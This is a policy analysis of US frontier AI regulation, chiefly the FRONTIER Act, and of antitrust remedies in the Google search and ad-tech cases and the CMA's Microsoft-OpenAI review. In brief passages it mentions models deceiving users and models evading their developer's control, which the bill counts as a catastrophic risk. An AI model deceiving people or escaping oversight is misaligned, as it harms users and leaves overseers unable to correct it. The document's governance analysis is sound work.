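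Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for looking beyond individual models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They distinguish between rules based on a model's properties, rules based on how AI is used, and rules based on the company developing it. They prefer rules that apply based on the company's size, for instance to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

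Their main objection to model-based triggers is that training computation is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when it had more time to work on a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the same 10^26-operation threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Operations are also hard to count. A model whose main training uses 7 × 10^25 operations and whose later training uses another 2 × 10^25 falls below the threshold. If the developer also used 2 × 10^25 operations to generate artificial training data, counting them would put the model over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act does not specify whether they count.

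Rules on use have a different weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's deception arises during training, and that its users can seldom detect it and may be its victims. They also discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required businesses to have risk plans if they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. They think its wording could have covered a small business that just advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

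Regulating the company lets an inspector look at dangers that testing a model would miss. For example, an employee might sabotage a safety system, management might quietly abolish a committee that could delay a release, or dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug rarely changes that way after it leaves the factory, so regulators can concentrate on the drug itself.

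The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. The bill covers a company only if it has at least one model above 10^26 operations, and the company's size then determines most of its duties. The verifier can examine the committee and the protection against sabotage. But the framework only has to cover models above the threshold, and the definition of catastrophic risk also refers only to those models, so a descendant of o1-mini could fall outside both even at the largest developer. The cybersecurity provision has a similar gap. It protects weights, but Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that a foreign government could steal a training method and use it to build its own model.

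Company-level regulation governs conduct, though it can sound structural because it concerns the organisation. If an inspector finds that managers ignore their safety staff, the inspector can recommend new procedures, but the same shareholders will still profit from an early release. Even a recommendation to give a safety committee a veto would change how the company makes decisions without changing who owns it. In antitrust terms, this resembles an internal firewall or a monitor.

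Conduct rules triggered by company size are still conduct rules even if they affect market structure, because the large developers keep everything they own. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a high spending threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance and so reduces the pressure towards concentration. That is a reason to write conduct rules carefully.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Most duties in the bill depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

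The single-incident test leaves out harm that builds up across separate incidents. If a model carried out twenty unrelated frauds that each cost the victims $100 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no one fraud would reach the threshold. A verifier might treat them as one incident if they had a common cause, but the bill gives no guidance on where one incident ends and another begins.

The bill also omits some large harms that people direct a model to cause. If executives used a model to manipulate an election, the model would be acting under human supervision and would not have evaded anyone's control, so the risk would fall outside the definition unless it involved help with a listed weapon. The bill mostly leaves out damage from dependence on a single developer, too. If hospitals and banks relied on one company's model and it stopped working, the losses could be huge, but an ordinary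 outage is not one of the three listed events. The bill also excludes lost equity value from property damage, so a fall in share prices does not count.

Each developer's risk is assessed separately, and nobody has to add up the risk from all developers or consider whether competition is making them less careful. The definition also doesn't cover one company gaining so much power through AI that rivals and governments can no longer restrain it. Someone might want a structural rule to address these kinds of risk.

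A narrow definition has advantages, however. Verifiers can more easily investigate whether a model helps with a biological weapon than whether it is bad for democracy. A narrow definition also limits the government's power to shut a model down, and a broader one would make it easier for officials to use that power against a company they disliked. A law could use a wide definition for reporting and a narrow one for emergency orders, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same definition for both.

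### What the bill does about ownership

None of the bill's nine sections requires merger approval, orders a divestiture, caps shareholdings or limits the number of developers. Ownership appears mainly in provisions that help officials apply the conduct rules. A privately held large developer must disclose everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did so in the past five years. The threshold for a publicly traded developer is 50 per cent, so its disclosure statement might list no owners. The developer must renew the statement when a frontier model changes hands, but officials have no power to stop the transfer.

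The exception is a structural rule that bars a large developer from hiring an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other. The rule applies to the relationship between developer and auditor, not to the AI industry itself. An auditor that owned shares in a developer would lose money by publishing a damaging report, and the ban removes that motive to withhold one.

Even with the ban, auditors have a reason to be lenient. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and although the fee cannot depend on the findings, a strict auditor may lose the contract the following year. Verifiers have the same problem, but they also need a government licence, which they can lose if models they have verified turn out to be unsafe and they failed to warn of the problem. That gives them a reason to be strict, although their almost complete immunity from lawsuits weakens it.

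The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on competition among verifiers, but not among developers. The report would cover how many licensed verifiers there are, what keeps others from entering the market and how independent verifiers are of the AI industry.

Suppose, for example, that two large developers merge. Over three years, the first had revenue of $4 billion and AI spending of $8 billion, and the second had $2 billion and $4 billion. If they did no business with each other, the merged company has revenue of $6 billion and AI spending of $12 billion, enough to make it a very large developer.

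| Duty | Two separate companies | Merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Two | One, covering all its frontier models |
| Yearly audit | Two | One |
| Summary of risks from internal use | One from each company, normally every three months | One, normally every three months |
| Disclosure of owners | Two statements | One, updated when the models change hands |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | None | At least every six months |
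| Reports on new models | For every model released | The same |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | The same |
| Ordinary penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, for a company with more revenue |

The merged company faces stricter supervision because it has crossed the size threshold, and it normally has 90 days to hire a verifier. If both companies had already been very large, the merger would have added no duty, and two independent assessments would have become one. An emergency order against either company would bind its successor, so the companies could not escape it by merging. The antitrust agencies, whose concern is competition, would still decide whether the companies should merge, and nobody applying the FRONTIER Act would have a say in that decision.

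The calculation assumes that the acquired company's earlier revenue and spending count in full, but the bill does not make this clear. Read literally, the bill's definition of "affiliate" also covers only companies under control "through an intermediary", so it might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it could matter where a merger leaves the two businesses as separate legal entities.

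A breakup would have the opposite effect. If a court divided the merged company into independent halves, each with revenue of $3 billion and spending of $6 billion, neither would need a verifier, and officials could not lower the thresholds to cover them again. Unless the court or Congress provided otherwise, a structural remedy intended to weaken a powerful developer would therefore remove the strictest safety supervision from both successors.

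### Other laws and proposals

Existing state laws also rely on conduct rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in a state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws limits mergers or requires a developer to sell anything.

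The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in these areas. It would leave in place general laws that do not target AI developers, which should include state antitrust laws. States would therefore lose much of their power to write safety rules for developers but could still challenge the developers' mergers.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from attack and report serious incidents. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes broad effects on society and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Fines for these providers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission can also require a provider to withdraw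 a model from the market, but it cannot use these provisions to change who owns the provider.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress. It would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government would have to prove in court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before it could block a model, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before a court reviewed its decision.

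The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further on paper. It would forbid developers to deploy advanced models unless they took part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would also have to develop options for government oversight in case superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, seemed likely to arise. The bill mentions nationalisation as one option, which would be the most drastic kind of structural measure because the state would own the developer. But the bill's immediate requirements are conduct rules. Officials would only prepare the option of nationalisation, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out.

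### How far a conduct power can reach

Conduct rules can be severe. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the order as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

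The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which it normally uses to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Letting a foreigner use such technology inside the United States can count as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known American use of these powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

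According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that the administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Because the government did not publish its evidence, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was justified.

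The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models, according to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, so an older model would handle some routine coding requests for a time. In less than three weeks, the use of a power over conduct had led to every customer losing access to a product, a change in its design, and promises about later models, without changing Anthropic's ownership.

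An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have similar force but require more procedure. The Secretary of Commerce would have to describe the danger with reasonable particularity and state what would end the order. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, although the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on current facts.

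These procedures might not have put Fable back online sooner. The June suspension lasted 18 days. Under the bill, a developer has ten days to request a hearing, the Secretary has another 30 days to decide, and courts generally cannot halt a provisional order in the meantime. The requirement to show an imminent catastrophic risk would protect developers more. If Anthropic's account is right and the technique found only minor flaws, such a risk would have been hard to show.

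The bill would also stop the government from using other powers to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit may be easy to avoid. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to "diversion risks", the danger that exported technology will reach the wrong people. A future secretary could give the same reason for a new export order, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. The clause could also affect structural measures. If an agency tried to separate a developer from its computing supplier because of an imminent catastrophe, the bill might allow it to use only emergency orders.

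The June order worked quickly because Anthropic could switch off access to the models. It would have achieved much less if the company had already published the weights.

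## Two Google monopoly cases in which courts refused a breakup

The FRONTIER Act leaves ownership to antitrust law, under which the government normally has to prove that a company acted illegally before a court will break it up. The DOJ has proved illegal conduct by Google twice, in 2024 over its search engine and in 2025 over its advertising software. In both cases the department asked the judge to make Google sell part of its business, and the judge ordered conduct remedies instead. For a few months in the search case, the department also wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic.

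### The proposed sale of Google's AI investments

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general internet search. Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches. In 2021 it paid Apple, Samsung and other companies more than $26 billion to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. These contracts covered devices and browsers that accounted for about half of American searches, and they left rivals little chance of replacing it.

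The largest remedy the DOJ proposed in November 2024 was the sale of Chrome, Google's web browser. The department also wanted to bar Google from owning any part of a search competitor, or of a company whose AI product might replace a search engine. Google would have had to sell any such stakes it already held, including its stake in Anthropic.

People had started asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, so a company such as Anthropic might become the competitor that Google's contracts had kept out. The department wanted to stop Google from buying a stake in that competitor first. A shareholder may learn a rival's plans or influence them, and even a passive shareholder has less reason to compete hard. Court filings reported in March 2025 put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14 per cent. If Google took $100 million of profit from Anthropic, it would bear about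 $14 million of the loss through its stake, so it would gain only about $86 million. The same filings showed that Google had no votes and no seat on Anthropic's board, which made it less able to influence the company.

Anthropic objected in early 2025 that a rapid forced sale could lower its market value and make it harder to raise money. Buyers offer less when they know the seller faces a deadline, and the low price may become the starting point for the next investment round. A company worth $60 billion after a funding round gives up 5 per cent of its shares to raise $3 billion, but it would give up 7.5 per cent if the forced sale cut that value to $40 billion. Anthropic was defending its own interests, but its objection was serious because the remedy might have weakened one of the companies best placed to compete with Google.

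In March 2025 the DOJ dropped its proposal to make Google sell its AI investments. It said evidence from AI companies had convinced it that banning such investments could have unintended consequences in a changing industry. It replaced this structural remedy with a conduct remedy, asking the court to make Google give advance notice of new AI investments so that officials would have time to consider a structural one. The department could then have investigated a deal and sued to block it under ordinary merger law, which is harder to apply to stakes that stop short of control, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI.

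Mehta did not order that either. Digiday, a trade publication on media and advertising, listed new reporting requirements for Google's investments among the requests he refused. The government's attempt to use the search case to control who owns AI developers therefore failed, although Mehta's order restricted how Google distributes its own AI products.

### The causal link and the sale of Chrome

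American judges take their test for breaking up a monopolist largely from the 2001 appeals court ruling in the Microsoft case. To win the case, the government only has to show that the illegal conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to the company's monopoly. For a breakup, the court wanted a clearer indication that the conduct had created or preserved the company's market power.

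The two standards can lead to different answers about the same contracts. Suppose Google, with 90 per cent of searches, would still have had 85 per cent if it had never signed the exclusive contracts. Its illegal conduct would then explain little of its dominance, and a breakup would mostly punish it for having a popular product. If its share would have been only 50 per cent, the case for a breakup would be much stronger. Nobody can observe what share Google would have had without the contracts, so the side that has to prove it is likely to lose.

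In his decision of 2 September 2025, Mehta held that the department had not shown a strong enough link between Google's contracts and its continued monopoly. The contracts had helped to maintain the monopoly, but so had the quality of Google's search engine, its early investment and its brand. The test is awkward because a company that keeps rivals out for a decade also destroys the best evidence of how those rivals would have done. The Microsoft court itself accepted, when it discussed liability, that the wrongdoer should bear the resulting uncertainty. The argument for a stricter standard at the remedy stage is that a breakup also affects users, employees and business partners who did nothing wrong, and is hard to reverse if ordered by mistake.

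Mehta's other objection was that the department had chosen the wrong asset. The illegal contracts were with other companies, such as Apple. Google had also made its own search engine the default in Chrome, and about a fifth of American searches came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, but it had not used the browser to impose the illegal restrictions. Mehta also expected a sale to be messy and risky, because Chrome depends on Google's engineers and computer systems and a buyer would have had to replace much of what made it work. In the terms of the FTC's merger study, Chrome was closer to a set of selected assets than to an ongoing business.

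Generative AI gave Mehta a further reason for caution. *Antitrust* (Picker, 2025), a casebook, reprints part of the opinion, in which he explains that his new findings of fact mainly concern changes in the market since the first trial. Companies such as OpenAI were better equipped, in both money and technology, to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in years. An Apple executive had testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser fell for the first time in April 2025. Mehta thought chatbots might replace search engines, though he did not find that they already had, and he was reluctant to restructure a market that could soon change on its own.

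Yet the same development led Mehta to extend the order to Gemini, Google's chatbot. If chatbots were going to compete with search engines, Google might use exclusive contracts to win the chatbot market too. He was willing to act on an uncertain forecast when the remedy was a ban on certain contracts, which would do little harm if the forecast was wrong.

### What Google has to do in the search market

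The order bars Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, but Google may still pay to be the default. In December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts to one year so that competitors can regularly make a better offer. Whether this helps depends on whether any competitor can afford to outbid Google. A search engine that earns less per search than Google can offer Apple less for the default position, even if Apple is free to accept its offer.

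Google must also share information from its search index, its catalogue of web pages, and some data about how people use its results. Data on which results people click helps improve a search engine, and Google's contracts had given it far more searches to learn from than its rivals. Qualified competitors may also buy search results and search advertisements from Google while they develop their own. These are compulsory access and data-sharing remedies, so they depend on the quality of what Google supplies.

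The order lasts six years. According to Digiday, Google had asked for three and the government for ten. A Technical Committee of five experts helps the government and the court enforce the order. Mehta rejected a general ban on Google favouring its own services. He also rejected rules against retaliation because he found the government's wording too vague to enforce. Leaving out a retaliation ban avoids the kind of argument that followed the Ticketmaster order, but it gives less protection to phone makers that fear Google's reaction.

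### The conflict of interest in online advertising

The second case concerned the software that places display ads on news sites and other web pages. When someone opens a page, the publisher's *ad server* offers the ad space to *ad exchanges*, which collect bids from advertisers, and the ad server picks the winner. Google owned the dominant ad server, DFP, which had 91 per cent of the market, and the dominant exchange, AdX. It also owned AdWords, now called Google Ads, which many advertisers use to buy space. A Google employee compared the arrangement to a large bank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

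In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges and had illegally tied the two products. One of the practices she condemned, called "last look", let Google's exchange, AdX, see the best competing bid before making its own. Suppose a rival exchange bids $2.00 for an ad space and an advertiser on AdX would pay up to $3.00. AdX can win with $2.01 if it sees the rival's bid. If it has to guess, it might bid $2.50, and the publisher would earn 49 cents more.

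The government's lawyers thought that Google would find other ways to favour itself as long as it had a reason to. AdX kept about 20 per cent of what advertisers paid, so on a $10 ad sale Google earned a $2 exchange fee if AdX won and no exchange fee if a rival did. If Google sold AdX, it would no longer have that fee to protect through its ad server. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) argued that conduct rules would require Google "to act contrary to its economic incentives and past behavior".

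They also argued that a conduct order could fail even if Google obeyed it. Publishers will not spend the money to move to a new ad server, and rivals will not spend the money to build one, unless they believe competition will be fair for years to come. The department said only a change of ownership would provide that assurance. All but one of the industry witnesses from outside Google agreed that conduct remedies would not be enough. The exception was the chief executive of wikiHow, a website that received 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue from a licensing agreement with Google. Many of the others worked for Google's competitors or for publishers, which also stood to gain from the outcome these witnesses recommended.

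Google replied that the government's own witnesses had conceded the main point. According to Google's post-trial filing, they had testified that its proposed remedies would restore competition if Google followed them. The government's lead economist had also agreed, when the judge questioned him, that a sale would be unnecessary if the court imposed and enforced well-designed conduct remedies. Both concessions assume that the rules would work, which was the point in dispute. But they showed that the government's case for a sale rested on predictions about evasion and enforcement, which the judge could reject without accepting Google's account of the past.

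PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital advertising, described what each side requested. The last column shows the court's decisions, including details that emerged later.

| Question | The government's request | Google's proposal | The court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns AdX? | A buyer, within 12 months | Google | Google |
| Who can see the code for DFP's final auction? | Everyone, within 12 months, under a neutral administrator | Google | Google, but it must disclose more about how its auctions work |
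| Who owns the rest of DFP? | Possibly a buyer, if competition had not returned after three years | Google | Google |
| How do rival ad servers reach AdX? | Through an independent AdX, with conduct rules as support | Real-time bids from AdX | Real-time bids from AdX, with links to open-source software as well |
| How long do conduct rules last? | Ten or fifteen years (accounts differ) | Six years | Six years |
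| Who checks? | A trustee with full access to the source code | A monitor | A monitor and a technical committee |

The court treated publishing DFP's auction code as a structural proposal, although Google would have kept its own copy. Because Google could not have taken the code back, publication would have resembled a one-time transfer of data, which is close to a divestiture.

### Judge Brinkema's reasons

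On 2 September 2026, Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals and accepted most of the conduct remedies, with changes. PPC Land (2026) reported that day that her two-page order gave no reasons. Her opinion remained under seal for another two weeks.

According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), Brinkema agreed with Google that courts do not use divestiture to remedy unlawful tying. There is some logic in this, because a court can stop a company from forcing customers to take two products together by ordering it to supply them separately. The argument is weaker for the rest of the case, because Brinkema had also found that Google monopolised both markets. The DOJ had stressed that Google *acquired* these monopolies through illegal conduct, whereas in search it had only maintained one. The causal link that Mehta found too weak in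 the search case was therefore probably much stronger here, but Brinkema still refused a breakup.

Brinkema thought that data sharing and compulsory connections with competing products could achieve the same result as a sale with less disruption. In response to the government's argument about confidence, she also held that structural remedies are not meant to provide "certainty" that a monopolist will have no incentive to break the law again. In her view, the law did not entitle publishers and rivals to such a guarantee, even if they might want one before investing. Montoya objects that Brinkema gave too little weight to evidence that Google had replaced one unfair practice with another and had violated remedies in other countries.

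The lack of a buyer also counted against the sale. Some companies had told the court they were interested in AdX but would not commit until they had examined the business. Montoya considers this normal for an acquisition, and she is right that few companies would promise to buy a complicated exchange without seeing its accounts. In merger cases, the FTC can make the merging companies find an upfront buyer because they need its approval. Here, Google did not want to sell, so the government had to persuade the court that a sale was realistic without Google's cooperation.

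The government's timetable was also ambitious. It wanted Google to publish the auction code within 12 months, but a software expert at the trial had estimated about 24 months, according to PPC Land. However, Google's own documents showed that it had studied closing AdX and publishing the code, which suggests that both steps were conceivable.

The likely delay also made a sale less attractive. At closing arguments in November 2025, Brinkema said that conduct remedies "could go forward whether there is an appeal pending or not", whereas a divestiture probably could not, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. If an appeal lasts two years, a mediocre remedy that begins at once may help publishers more during that time than a good one that begins afterwards. But if courts weigh delay this way, a defendant can make a structural remedy less attractive by promising to appeal.

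Brinkema also considered that AI might threaten the stability and growth of display advertising on the open web. The DOJ had argued that this would help Google, because chatbots and AI summaries were taking visitors from publishers' websites without replacing ad servers or exchanges. Publishers would have fewer ads to sell and would still depend on Google to sell them. Both predictions could be true, since AI can shrink the market without reducing Google's share of it. In that case, AI would be no reason to expect more competition.

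European officials have been more willing to consider a sale. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for similar conduct and took the preliminary view that only selling part of the business would end the conflict of interest, according to The Next Web's *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. Google offered product changes instead and challenged the decision in court. The Commission's case shows that a regulator could reasonably disagree with Brinkema's conclusion, although its view was preliminary and not an order to sell.

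### The obligations in the advertising case

Google's main obligation is to make its products work with those of its rivals. AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, open-source software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges at once. The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a significant victory and said that Google had made new concessions while its executives were testifying, and more after the trial. One of the post-trial concessions was a promise that AdWords would not discriminate in its bidding.

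A publisher can therefore leave DFP without losing AdX's bids, and can reach Google's advertisers without using AdX. Google may not favor its own exchange and ad server when it sends AdWords bids, unless advertisers' instructions about the return they want require it, nor may it build a private channel between AdWords and DFP. The order also bans last look and "first look", which gave AdX the first chance to buy a space. It again lets publishers set different minimum prices for different buyers, a right Google had already restored in December 2025, seven months after offering to do so in *Our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case* (2025).

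These rules directly address the practices the judge condemned, but they have gaps. The data-sharing and connection requirements do not apply to DV360, Google's tool for large advertisers. Brinkema also rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation, as Mehta had in the search case. A publisher that moves to a rival ad server will still need Google's advertisers, much as a venue that changed ticket sellers still needed Live Nation's concerts.

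### Who supervises the orders

The DOJ had warned Brinkema that conduct remedies would turn the court and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats". It relied on the Supreme Court's 1961 du Pont decision, which called divestiture simpler to administer than an order that judges have to police. In a 2021 case about college sports, the Supreme Court similarly warned that a court is unlikely to be good at enforcing a detailed order from day to day. The Current reported that one of the government's lawyers predicted Google would "test boundaries every step of the way".

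Advertising auctions make that supervision especially difficult. They finish in a fraction of a second, and Google could disadvantage a rival exchange by sending it slightly less information, or the same information slightly later. If the rival's bids then missed the deadline, the publisher would see only that the rival rarely won, not whether Google had caused the delay, the rival's software was slow or advertisers had lost interest. An expert with access to the code might find the cause, but would have to know where to look in software that Google changes all the time.

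The government's alternative would also have required the court to supervise Google. The government wanted years of conduct rules as well as a sale of AdX, and a trustee who could inspect Google's source code. Google would have kept AdWords, so it would still have had some reason to favour its own tools. Selling AdX would have had the benefit of making supervision less important, but the government's 2025 request was not the "simple order of divestiture" that the Supreme Court described in 1961.

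The two sides disagreed about supervision even before the advertising order took effect. Brinkema gave them 30 days to draft a joint judgment, and they filed a 41-page document with their competing wording in square brackets. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) describes disagreements about deadlines, data access and the monitor's powers. The government included a section on enforcement that Google left out as unnecessary. Publishers outside the United States might have to wait up to 24 months under Google's wording, or longer if local law required it. Brinkema had not signed a judgment when Rijo's report appeared on 6 October.

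The deadlines matter because the order, unlike a sale of AdX, is temporary. Brinkema expects Google to carry out the changes within 15 months. If the order's six-year term starts when those 15 months do, the complete remedy will operate for four years and nine months. A foreign publisher that waits 24 months will get four years. A competitor that builds a new ad server must recover its investment before the order expires or trust Google to keep cooperating afterwards.

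Similar arguments continue in the search case. In October 2026 Google told Mehta's court that the DOJ and the states were demanding more than he had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Some disagreement is normal when a company has to turn a legal order into software, and it does not prove bad faith on either side. But each dispute uses up part of the order's six-year term, and delay usually harms Google less than it harms the rivals waiting for access.

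### The appeals

Google appealed in the search case in January 2026, and the DOJ and a group of states filed their own appeal the following month. The case is now before the federal appeals court in Washington, which also decided the Microsoft appeal. Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, which would also void the remedies. The government can use its appeal to challenge Mehta's refusal to order a sale of Chrome, but it would have to persuade the appeals court that he misapplied its causal test or abused his discretion.

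The advertising case is not yet on appeal, because the parties normally have to wait for a final judgment. Google has said since 2025 that it will contest the finding about its tools for publishers. The government has praised the conduct remedies without ruling out an appeal over the breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. That praise may make the government's appeal harder, since Google can quote it as evidence that the existing remedies are substantial.

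American agencies have failed in all three recent attempts to break up a large technology company, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* noted. Besides the two Google cases, the third was the FTC's suit against Meta, which failed at an earlier stage because the judge found no illegal monopoly. Cases against Amazon and Apple have yet to reach trial. The three losses suggest that even a government that proves its case should expect conduct remedies, though a breakup remains legally possible and the states may still obtain one against Live Nation.

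### What a court could do to an AI developer

A judge in an antitrust case could break up an AI developer only if the developer had violated antitrust law. A large market share is not a violation in itself, and neither is building a dangerous model. If a dominant developer skipped its safety tests, lost control of a model and caused serious damage, it might owe compensation or face penalties under other laws, but an antitrust court would have no violation to remedy. The DOJ could not ask for a breakup on the ground that two smaller companies would be more careful.

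If the developer had also broken antitrust law, the remedy would still have to fit that violation. If it had paid cloud companies to deny computing power to its rivals, for example, the direct remedy would be to end those contracts. A court might go further and order the developer to sell a data centre business, but under the Microsoft test the government would need clear evidence that the contracts had given the developer its market power. The developer would reply that people used its models because they were better, as Google did about its search engine. The government would have an easier task if the developer had illegally bought a competitor, because that company would be the obvious thing to sell.

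Conduct remedies can reach beyond the market where the violation took place. Mehta's order covers Gemini, although the case was about search engines, and Brinkema's covers AdWords, although she had dismissed the claim that Google monopolised that kind of tool. Both judges wanted to prevent Google from using a neighbouring product to recover what the orders took away. A court could use the same reasoning to restrict an AI developer's future contracts, but not to require tests for biological weapons, because such tests have nothing to do with restoring competition.

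A structural remedy might still make AI safer by accident. The 2024 proposal would have removed Google's financial interest in Anthropic, which someone worried about the concentration of AI in a few companies might have welcomed. But the department was concerned with competition in search, and it withdrew the proposal over concerns about competition in AI. It had no reason to ask whether Anthropic would test its models more carefully under different shareholders, and Mehta would have had no authority to decide the case on that basis.

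Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. The government sued over Google's search contracts in October 2020 and got its remedies decision almost five years later, by which time chatbots had changed the market enough to affect the result. A judge deciding whether to split an AI developer would face even more uncertainty, because the product in the case would itself be changing. Mehta and Brinkema both treated that kind of uncertainty as a reason not to order a breakup. Congress could let officials break up companies without proof of a violation, but judges cannot do so under current antitrust law.

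## Microsoft, OpenAI and the limits of merger control

Merger control is easier to use against ownership ties than a monopoly case is, because the government does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. But the deal has to count as a merger, and most big investments in AI developers have not. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) reports that by August 2026, authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed eight transactions between AI companies and large technology firms and placed nearly all of them outside merger law.

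### When an investment counts as a merger

In Britain, the CMA can review a deal that gives one company control over another if the target's UK turnover exceeds a set threshold or the two companies together supply more than 25 per cent of some product or service. If the deal has already closed, the CMA has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation, counted from the closing or from the day it learns the important facts, whichever is later.

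British law recognises three levels of control. A shareholder with most of the votes has *legal control*. A shareholder with 40 per cent may have *de facto control* if the others are scattered and seldom vote, because it can then still decide everything. An investor with *material influence* can affect the company's policy but not decide it. Such an investor might be able to veto certain plans, such as a proposed product, or might supply something the company needs, but it cannot choose which products the company makes.

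A move from one level to the next counts as a new merger, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains. The CMA can therefore return to an old investment if the investor gains more power.

### The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since then, and Microsoft agreed. The CMA could have reviewed the partnership on that basis if it had acted in time. In 2019 its staff saw no need to investigate, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about its latest agreement with OpenAI, which came with a $10 billion investment. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft's influence probably dated from 2019 and the new agreement had not changed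 it.

When the CMA opened a case in December 2023, it was too late to review Microsoft's original influence over OpenAI. The CMA had to show that Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control, so Microsoft's admission that it had influence did it little harm.

The CMA opened the case because OpenAI briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent removed him on 17 November 2023 and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired him to run a new research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and Microsoft confirmed it would hire anyone who came. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would be replaced.

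After examining internal documents, the CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition, and Microsoft did not have the decisive say over the new board.

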